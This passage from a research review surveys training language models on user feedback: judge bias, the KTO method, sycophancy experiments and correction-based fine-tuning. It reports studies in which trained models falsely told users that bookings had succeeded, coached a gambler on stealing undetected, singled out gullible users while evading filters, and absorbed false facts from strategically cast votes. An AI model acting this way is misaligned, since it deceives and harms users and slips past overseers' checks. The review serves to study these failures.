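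When the judge compared the answers containing planted errors with the otherwise identical originals, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It seems to have missed the same errors when the two texts also differed in many other ways. According to a model that classified the changes, uninformed revisions contained more changes of style and informed ones more changes of substance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favored polished style.

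A follow-up test supports them. The model took uninformed revisions that still contained a planted error and revised them again, with or without the feedback. In 123 cases, only the second revision with feedback fixed the error, but the judge preferred it in just 34.2% of those cases.

They also suspect that a judge is worst at recognizing fixes that a similar model can't find for itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller model, only one of which had removed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% if it had needed the feedback. Some errors may simply be too subtle for it to fix alone or judge well. Either way, an automatic evaluation would be most likely to undervalue the corrections that teach a model something it couldn't have worked out.

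Adding more judges would help less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

### How well the explanation holds up

The evidence against the judge is strong for planted errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and human annotators largely agreed (kappa 0.81) with the automatic decisions about whether a revision had fixed it. With the larger model's revisions, the judge failed to choose the only corrected answer in 45% of 205 cases. That is a high error rate for a method many researchers use to compare models. In the small test with GPT-OSS-20B, however, the same judge chose the corrected answer in 95% of such cases.

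For real complaints the case is much weaker, because nobody knew the right answer. A revision counted as a success if it did what the user's message asked, and the model had read that message when it wrote the informed revision. This favours the informed revision whether or not the user was right. Suppose a chatbot correctly dates the Treaty of Münster to 1648 and the user replies, "No, it was 1658." An informed revision that changes the date to 1658 counts as a success, and an uninformed one that keeps 1648 counts as a failure. If the judge prefers 1648, the experiment records an error by the judge. The filter for general relevance should catch some of these cases, but it also relied on a model's judgement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say that for real conversations their measure is only an approximation.

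Human annotators also disagreed with many of the automatic decisions on real data, with a kappa of only 0.24 on 63 examples. The paper doesn't report the raw agreement, which can be high even when kappa is low if nearly all the decisions are the same. But on average, about 60% of the revisions of real answers counted as successes. If the annotators and the judge each accepted 60% of this sample, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on only about 63% of it.

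These doubtful decisions determined which pairs went into the last column of the table, and the results suggest that they made that column less reliable. With planted errors, restricting the count to pairs where only the informed revision had succeeded raised the judge's preference for it by 27 to 30 percentage points. With real complaints, the same restriction raised the preference by 19 points for the smaller model and by less than 2 for the larger one. Either the judge could barely detect real fixes by the larger model, or many of the supposed fixes made the answer no better. The experiment can't show which, because it has no human judgments of which revision was better overall. The researchers tried to collect some on a small scale but found it too hard, since the answers were long and covered subjects that the annotators didn't know.

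Even if the judge was often wrong, that would not fully explain Liu and colleagues' result. The rewritten answers did much better when the scorer was given the user's complaint, which suggests an easy way to improve any such evaluation. But they still won only 48% and 44% of the time, so they showed no advantage even then. This may be because the weak original answer influenced the rewrites. Testing that would require giving a model the request and the complaint without the old answer, which neither team did.

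## Experiments on user approval: what ratings reward

Training a model on ratings shifts it towards the kinds of answers that got a thumbs-up. Users may have given one because an answer was right, because it agreed with them or because it hid a failure, and the rating is the same in each case.

### How KTO learns from single thumbs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for answers that carry only a good or bad label. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, and tries to make this loss as small as possible on average over all rated answers:

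loss(x, y) = λ_y − v(x, y)

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β · (r − z₀)) if the user liked the answer

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β · (z₀ − r)) if the user disliked it

The symbols mean:

- x is the request and y is the answer.
- r compares the two models. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives this answer, divided by the probability that the frozen copy does. It is 0 at the start and rises as the answer becomes more likely.
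- z₀ is the reference point, the average of r over the answers the model in training would itself give. It measures how far the model has moved overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it roughly, by pairing requests with answers to other requests, and never let it fall below zero.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5.
- β sets how soon the curve flattens out. The usual value is 0.1.
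- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for liked and disliked answers, both normally 1. λ_y is whichever of the two applies.

Suppose one user likes a treaty summary that gives the year as 1648, and another dislikes a summary that gives 1658. Before training, r and z₀ are 0, so both answers have a loss of 0.5. After some training, r might be 15 for the liked answer and −15 for the disliked one, with z₀ at 5. The liked answer now has v = σ(0.1 × 10) = 0.73 and a loss of 0.27, and the disliked one has v = σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88 and a loss of 0.12. An r of 15 makes the exact text over three million times as likely as it was before training, but in a summary of 200 word fragments, each fragment is only about 8% more likely on average.

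The reference point discourages crude changes. If r for the liked answer rose to 15 but the model had drifted so far that z₀ was also 15, the loss would return to 0.5. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes liked answers from others. In the treaty case, that might be the correct date or a confident tone, and the label doesn't show which.

KTO treats every liked answer as good and every disliked answer as bad. Its formula has no term for how strongly the user felt, whether the user could judge the answer, or what users who gave no rating thought. A developer can adjust the weights when one label is rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down when there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up. This balances the two labels but doesn't correct nonresponse bias.

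KTO tolerates some wrong labels because the curve is nearly flat far from the reference point, so an answer there has little influence on training. If someone had clicked thumbs-up on a garbled answer whose r had fallen to −60, its influence in the example above would be less than 1% of what it was at the start. But KTO can also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two answers and equal weights, KTO moves towards the majority's choice when users contradict each other. Like any majority vote, this goes wrong when most users share the same bias, such as a liking for undeserved praise.

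KTO matched or beat DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of answers, in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But most of the labels came from splitting comparisons, counting the preferred answer as good and the other as bad. The tests therefore show that a model can learn well from binary labels, but not that users' clicks are good labels.

### Training a model on simulated approval

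Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used repeated rounds of KTO to find out what a model learns when it has only users' approval to go on. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | The simulated user | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a temptation such as gambling, theft or drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
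| Booking help | Wants a flight, hotel or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Not hearing about an error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

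The training ran as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, answered a sample of them.
3. Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10.
4. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest had no label.
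5. The researchers ran KTO on the labelled conversations and started again with the updated model, until ratings stopped rising.

Out of every 160 conversations, ten got a thumbs-up and ten a thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues chose this method because models were very bad at clicking only occasionally when told to. Under this method, the top sixteenth of conversations always gets a thumbs-up, so as the model becomes more flattering, an answer has to flatter even more to earn one. Real users have no such quota, although they may raise their expectations.

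Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed the same kinds of behavior. The researchers also trained a model only to imitate the best-rated conversations, and it developed them too, though more slowly. This suggests that the ratings, rather than KTO, caused the behavior.

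The booking result is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on unusual users. Almost anyone would rather hear that a flight is booked than that the system is down, and a user who can't see the failed tool call has no reason to doubt the good news. Lang and colleagues analyzed this situation in theory, and here a model learned to exploit it from ratings alone.

### Singling out a few users

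Most people in a therapy-like conversation probably would not reward encouragement to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore divided these users into a "gameable" group, who approved of such encouragement, and a group who preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

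In follow-up tests, the model learned to identify gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When the groups differed only in their favorite color, it learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not, faster than it had learned from the original notes. When the opening situations were identical, the model had to tell the groups apart from the conversation itself, and it gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

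A small group of users can have a large influence because thumbs mark only the best and worst conversations. If only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations get a thumbs-up, and 2% of users are always delighted, those users could supply almost a third of the thumbs-ups.

Random checks could miss the harmful behavior. If 2% of users were gameable and the model misbehaved with all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see two harmful ones on average, but would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity could miss it too. Scores often hardly changed after training with all users gameable, and with 2% gameable they were no different from the original model's.

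### Defences that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But it did improve the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really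 wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter was much less likely to recognize this as harmful.

Even where the filter detected harmful answers well, as in therapy conversations and political questions, the model could learn from the borderline cases that got through. After training, it gave answers that the filter would have rejected. Filtering the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model will avoid such answers.

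Reading the model's reasoning was not a simple remedy either, because a reviewer might find it reassuring. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although nobody had trained it to reason this way. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence of why the model gave the advice.

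### The limits of simulated users

Williams and colleagues built the bad incentives into their simulation. The booking tool always failed, and users who tried something harmful tended to enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Their experiment supports the claim that training on user ratings can produce manipulation or deception if some users reward such behavior and the model can identify them. The share of real users who would reward it is unknown.

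The simulation also left out some things that would hold a real model back. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so no user came back to complain after finding at the airport that they had no ticket. Except in the runs with safety data or filters, user ratings alone guided the training, whereas a developer would normally combine several signals. Real clicks would also be a noisier measure of satisfaction than the simulation's clean division into best and worst, and that noise would probably slow the learning. On the other hand, if dependent users click more often than others, their share of the ratings would be larger than their share of the users.

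A test on real people would be expensive and, in settings such as addiction, hard to justify. Williams and colleagues instead cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on annotators' approval could lead models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

No one appears to have published a direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models are better at reading people and usually have more safety training, so the result could change in either direction. The closest later experiment is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences instead of individual users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models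 were instructed to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so disinformation could still be rare after even the largest one if it was rare to begin with. The results still support the concern that models trained for approval learn to mislead.

### How people rate flattering advice

Experiments with real people have tested a milder form of the problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like,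 and the other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after flattering answers than after disapproving ones.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
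|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Making amends meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Neither a warm tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI made a clear difference to how people judged themselves or how willing they were to make amends.

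A developer who compared the two kinds of answer by ratings alone would have chosen the one that left people less willing to apologize. The gap in rated quality was modest, at 9% to 15%, but it appeared in all three experiments, and training can exploit a small but consistent difference. However, everyone in the study had to rate the answers, so it doesn't show whether flattered people are also more likely to give an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

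The design also left out neutral answers, because people often read them as agreement. Every answer either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody outside the conversation had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, in which case the disapproving chatbot gave them bad advice. The imagined conflicts have less of this problem, and the effects there were larger.

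Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The paper's main figure, that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do, appears to be an average of differences in percentage points, since the forum's rate on these posts was zero and a relative increase over zero is undefined. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter from the biologist Shaoshuai Meng, who objected that online strangers are a poor standard because people also flatter each other in real life. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had found similar results when they used paid crowdworkers instead. This dispute affects how sycophantic the models seem, but not the experiments, which compared two kinds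 of answer with each other.

Rates of sycophancy in ordinary use may be lower. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic report in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Cheng and colleagues, who chose cases in which agreeing was likely to be wrong.

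### When the same person asks and judges

Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) linked sycophancy to human preference data, finding that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) discusses a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering, and quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman on a more specific cause. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer, especially if that person is a user. A labeler who didn't write the prompt has no stake in being told that its writer is right.

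The best available evidence fits this idea only loosely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how much answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They then took how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, and subtracted how often it agreed less.

| Collection | Who judged | All claims | False or refuted moral and personal claims |
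|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing answers to their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if the requests were theirs | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Users of Chatbot Arena favored agreement most where it was least appropriate, as Schulman would predict. But the collections also differ in their topics, instructions and models, so the contrast can't be attributed to who wrote the prompt. The preference was also weak overall. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers agreed with the user equally in 52% of comparisons, and much of the preference for agreement was in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they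 generally prefer agreement. They also found a cause unrelated to ratings. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues indirectly test whether having a personal stake makes people reward flattery. People who discussed their own conflicts showed the weakest preference for it, at 0.46 points compared with 0.64 and 0.90 for the others. If a personal stake were the reason, their preference should have been the strongest. This doesn't refute Schulman, because the people with imagined conflicts were told to take the user's side of the story, and they read a single reply instead of holding a conversation. A proper test would have both the person who asked and a stranger rate the same answers.

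Written corrections have the same conflict of interest that Schulman describes, because the person who volunteers a correction is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt. If a chatbot tells a user that they owe their sister an apology, the user may write back, "No, you've misunderstood, she started it." Although that correction is specific, a model that learned from it would become more flattering. A user who is told that the sister is to blame has no reason to send a correction. Honest advice could therefore attract more corrections than flattery does, and a developer who counted corrections as errors would wrongly conclude that the honest advice was less accurate.

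A developer also can't expect users to point out flattery as a fault. Participants in the *Science* study often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and Fortune (2026) reports that they rated both kinds of answer about equally objective. They missed the flattery much as users miss a wrong date they believe, but they also had a reason to want to believe the flattery.

Schulman's concern applies least to factual corrections such as "It was 1648," which a developer can look up before training on them. It applies most to corrections about the user's own conduct, such as who started a family argument. A reviewer can see that the user is defending themselves, but the developer can't look up what happened and has to rely on judges with no stake in the answer.

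### Users who vote to change the model

All of this assumes that users rate answers sincerely. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a user who rates strategically can change a model that everyone shares, just by writing prompts and voting answers up or down. In their tests, such votes made models state invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code, including in contexts unlike those where the votes were cast. The models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine check of ability wouldn't have revealed the change.

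The finding held for both KTO and DPO, so KTO's tolerance of occasional wrong labels was not enough protection. Ratings can evidently change what a model treats as fact as well as its style.

The practical risk is harder to judge. Hillel and colleagues ran their main tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, and in a central experiment a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. One person could hardly supply a tenth of the ratings for a popular chatbot. But the researchers cite other work suggesting that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. If so, a larger pool of honest votes would give less protection than it seems to. No one has shown this kind of attack working on a major commercial product.

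Written corrections are at least as open to abuse as votes, since a user can state the falsehood they want the model to learn. Before training on either signal, a developer can check the claims in the upvoted answer or in the correction. Counting votes is not enough, because a strategic vote looks the same as a sincere one.

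## Training experiments on what users write

A developer who trains a model on users' follow-up messages has to decide how much of each message to use. Some methods keep only whether the user seemed pleased, which makes a message about as informative as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Others have a model rewrite the answer to address the complaint. In a newer method, the model compares its word choices with and without the message in its input.

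### Reducing the message to good or bad

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk that collected training data from its own conversations. A classifier estimated from the user's latest message whether they were satisfied. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot carried on and stored their next reply as an example to imitate. If not, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and later trained to predict the user's answer. The chatbot thus requested corrections after users volunteered signs of displeasure.

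The chatbot had to pick a real person's reply from 20 candidates. When trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation, it got 30.3% right, and adding 60,000 imitated replies and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 human examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 imitated replies. This is surprising because nearly half of the corrections, such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is", would have made no sense as replies.

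Hancock and colleagues also trained the chatbot on its own replies, which lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they kept only the replies that the classifier had scored as satisfactory, accuracy still fell, but only to 22.7%.

Five years later, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did get good results from answers that users had praised. They trained three models on about 8,400 such answers from LMSYS, and a human evaluator preferred the trained models to the untrained ones in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the untrained models had learned only to continue text, not to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have helped them. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen LMSYS answers instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the untrained model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. With two other automatic judges, the difference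 was four and six points. Using KTO to add answers that users had called wrong gained another one to four points.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used even less of each message. They took about three million replies that people had sent to Meta's BlenderBot and counted a chatbot's answer as good if the next reply was, for example, long or joyful. They trained a classifier to predict this, and the chatbot then wrote 20 drafts of each answer and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

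Choosing drafts likely to draw a reply of at least 20 words led crowdworkers to prefer the new chatbot to the old one by 12 points, but the share of unfriendly answers rose from 9% to 12.5%. Choosing drafts likely to draw any reply didn't improve the chatbot, and the share of controversial answers rose from 17% to 24.5%. People write back when something annoys them, so a reply is a poor sign of approval. Choosing drafts likely to draw a joyful reply gave the new chatbot a 9.5-point lead and halved the share of controversial answers.

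### When thanks become lessons

Most of these experiments trained a model once. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) instead trained a model on users' reactions every night for weeks. The model, which was very small at 0.6 billion parameters, shopped in a simulated online store on behalf of simulated users. Each night it trained on the attempts that a second model had marked as successful after reading only the request and the user's reaction. In comparison runs, which trained on attempts that had really succeeded, the score on new tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

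With users who reacted as people often do, two of five runs came close to that level, and the other three fell almost to zero after the first night. Each of those three runs had trained on one to three failures in which the user politely gave up. In one of these failures, the assistant bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers. The shopper wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the second model gave this reaction its top score.

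Kongsilp then built a version that first decided whether a message was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, while the fifth collapsed after training on a single give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but the strict filter let few through, and Kongsilp blames the decline on that shortage.

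In a second test, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but couldn't see whether it had done so. The second model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples the agent learned from were failures the customers had thanked it for. Interpreting reactions more accurately can't solve this problem, because the customers didn't know anything had gone wrong.

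A larger model would probably not break down after three bad examples, because most of what this one learned, and then lost, was how to complete a purchase at all. Across 97 runs in the store, those with a larger share of failures among the examples they learned from ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81), and this pattern may still hold for larger models.

### Rewriting answers with a stronger model

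A complaint can also show what the answer should have been. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini. As in their earlier comparison, GPT-4o-mini either revised the original answer to address the complaint or wrote a new one, and each method produced its own training set. A third set contained new answers to randomly chosen requests. Each set had 20,000 conversations. As a baseline, the researchers used KTO to train on the original answers, labelled good or bad according to the user's reaction.

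They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 longer and more detailed requests from WildBench, which come from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the results for training data from WildChat:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
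| KTO on the original answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but sharply lowered scores on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than before training. With data from LMSYS, the revised answers slightly raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score, did not change Mistral's, and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench.

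Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to look for unspoken wishes instead of doing what the request says. This is plausible because each training example paired the original request with the revised answer and left out the complaint. In the vegan pasta example, the model learns to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe. Such guesses may improve answers to short, open questions, but they are likely to lower scores on detailed requests.

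The loss doesn't seem to depend on one set of grading instructions. When the researchers graded Vicuna's WildBench answers with the judge supplied for that benchmark, the model trained on revised answers still came last. The significance tests support the gains on MT-Bench less than the researchers suggest. All the differences from training on random requests were significant, but for Mistral with LMSYS data the difference was a fall, from 6.02 to 5.86.

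KTO's weak results also don't show that a good-or-bad label is less useful than a correction. The KTO models learned from old answers, many by weaker models, while the others learned from GPT-4o-mini's answers. Even models trained on fresh answers to random requests, without any feedback, beat the KTO models in every column of the table.

### Rewriting answers with the same model

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers to WildChat users, without a stronger teacher model. They also had a model summarize each user's past conversations into a short profile of their preferences, such as formal language or plenty of statistics.

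Their first method, User-Guided Rewrites, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o finds messages in which the user tries again and gives feedback. These made up 26.5% of all user messages.
2. Llama revises its answer to take account of the message.
3. A reward model that knows the user's profile scores both versions. The researchers discard the pair if the revision scores lower than the original, and apply a further filter for quality.
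4. DPO trains Llama to prefer the revision to the original for a user with that profile.

The second method, User-Based Rewards, needs no follow-up message. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, the reward model picks the best and worst for that user's profile, and DPO trains on the pair. The user's messages in other conversations affect the choice only through the profile.

For each method, Jin and colleagues also trained a comparison model without the information about the user. The first column shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, imitating the user, preferred the new answer to ChatGPT's original one. The other two columns show results on standard tests in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to requests that aren't tied to a particular user.

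| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Answers rewritten without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| User-Guided Rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the profile | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| User-Based Rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement came from other parts of the training process. Using the user's message added 5.7 points on the test that imitated users, but only 0.5 on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figures in the table are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. Without that adjustment, the message appears to add 7.5 points, so it may mainly have taught the model to write longer answers. The profile also made little difference on the standard tests.

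These results fit the earlier finding that much real feedback is personal. Knowing what one user complained about helps a model please that user but does much less for everyone else. Ten human participants preferred the trained models to the untrained Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. The participants didn't compare the trained models with the versions that left out the user's messages or profile, so the evidence that this information helped comes only from automatic judges.

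With filtering, User-Guided Rewrites gained 23.4 points on the test that imitated users and 17.7 on the standard tests, but without it they gained only 2.5 and 3.3. Much of the gain therefore depended on using the reward model to select which complaints to follow. The users had been complaining about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers replaced these with Llama's to avoid training on another company's model, so some complaints may not have fitted the new answers.

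Jin and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics problems with simulated users, who said things like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" without giving the right answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, with gains in science and general knowledge. But human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so the simulated users were more reliable than real ones. The experiment also lacked a comparison with solutions rewritten without the users' comments, so some of the gain may have had another cause.

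### Learning from hindsight

Rewriting produces a whole new answer, even if only one word was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message to judge each word of the old answer instead. Their method is a form of self-distillation, because the model learns from a version of itself that has seen the message:

1. Take a conversation up to some request, the chatbot's answer and the user's follow-up.
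2. Calculate how likely the model is to write each successive piece of that answer when it sees only the conversation up to the request.
3. Calculate the same probabilities again with the follow-up added to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
4. Train the model to make each piece more likely if the follow-up raised its probability, and less likely if the follow-up lowered it.

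The training signal for each piece is the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

The symbols mean:

- x is the conversation up to and including the request.
- y_i is the i-th piece, or token, of the answer, usually a word or part of a word.
- y_<i is the part of the answer before that token.
- o is the user's follow-up message.
- π is the probability that the model gives to the token.
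- A_i is positive if the token looks better in hindsight and negative if it looks worse.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The chatbot writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." To use invented probabilities, suppose the model would write "YES" with a probability of 0.70 before seeing the reply and 0.75 after. The signal is log(0.75/0.70), or about +0.07, so training hardly changes the probability of that word. If the probability of continuing with a comma falls from 0.60 to 0.03, the signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, and training strongly discourages the comma. One complaint can therefore penalize the unwanted part of an answer and leave the correct part almost unchanged, whereas a thumbs-down would count against both.

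The prompt includes the user's follow-up, but the model scores each token of the answer using only the prompt and the tokens before it. A follow-up such as "It was 1648" is clear without the rest of the answer, so it should lower the probability of 1658 as soon as the model reaches the date. "That year is wrong" would probably lower it much less, because nothing in the input shows which year the user had read.

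Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, this training raises the reward that the user privately attaches to answers. They assume that the user chooses what to write according to that reward, and that the model draws the correct statistical conclusion from what the user writes. These assumptions resemble those of the choice formula in the theory section. Even if both held, the method would train the model to give users whatever they wanted, including flattery.

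The researchers trained several models on about 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*, a set of WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. They also tried training on the same number of random WildChat conversations.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
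| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

Training on selected conversations improved the larger model on every test. Training on random conversations produced smaller gains and a slight loss on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. The smaller model gained more than eight points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, mostly improved by two points or less.

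The IFEval results are useful because a program checks whether the answers follow instructions such as a word limit, so an LLM judge's preferences can't explain them. The test has only about 540 prompts, though, so a gain of 1.1 points is about six more correct answers. The paper gives no margins of error for the scores in the table, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from simply copying those answers. The experiment shows that follow-up messages can improve a model without a rewriting step or a reward model. But the researchers didn't test a version in which the model learned only that the user was unhappy, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on what the messages say.

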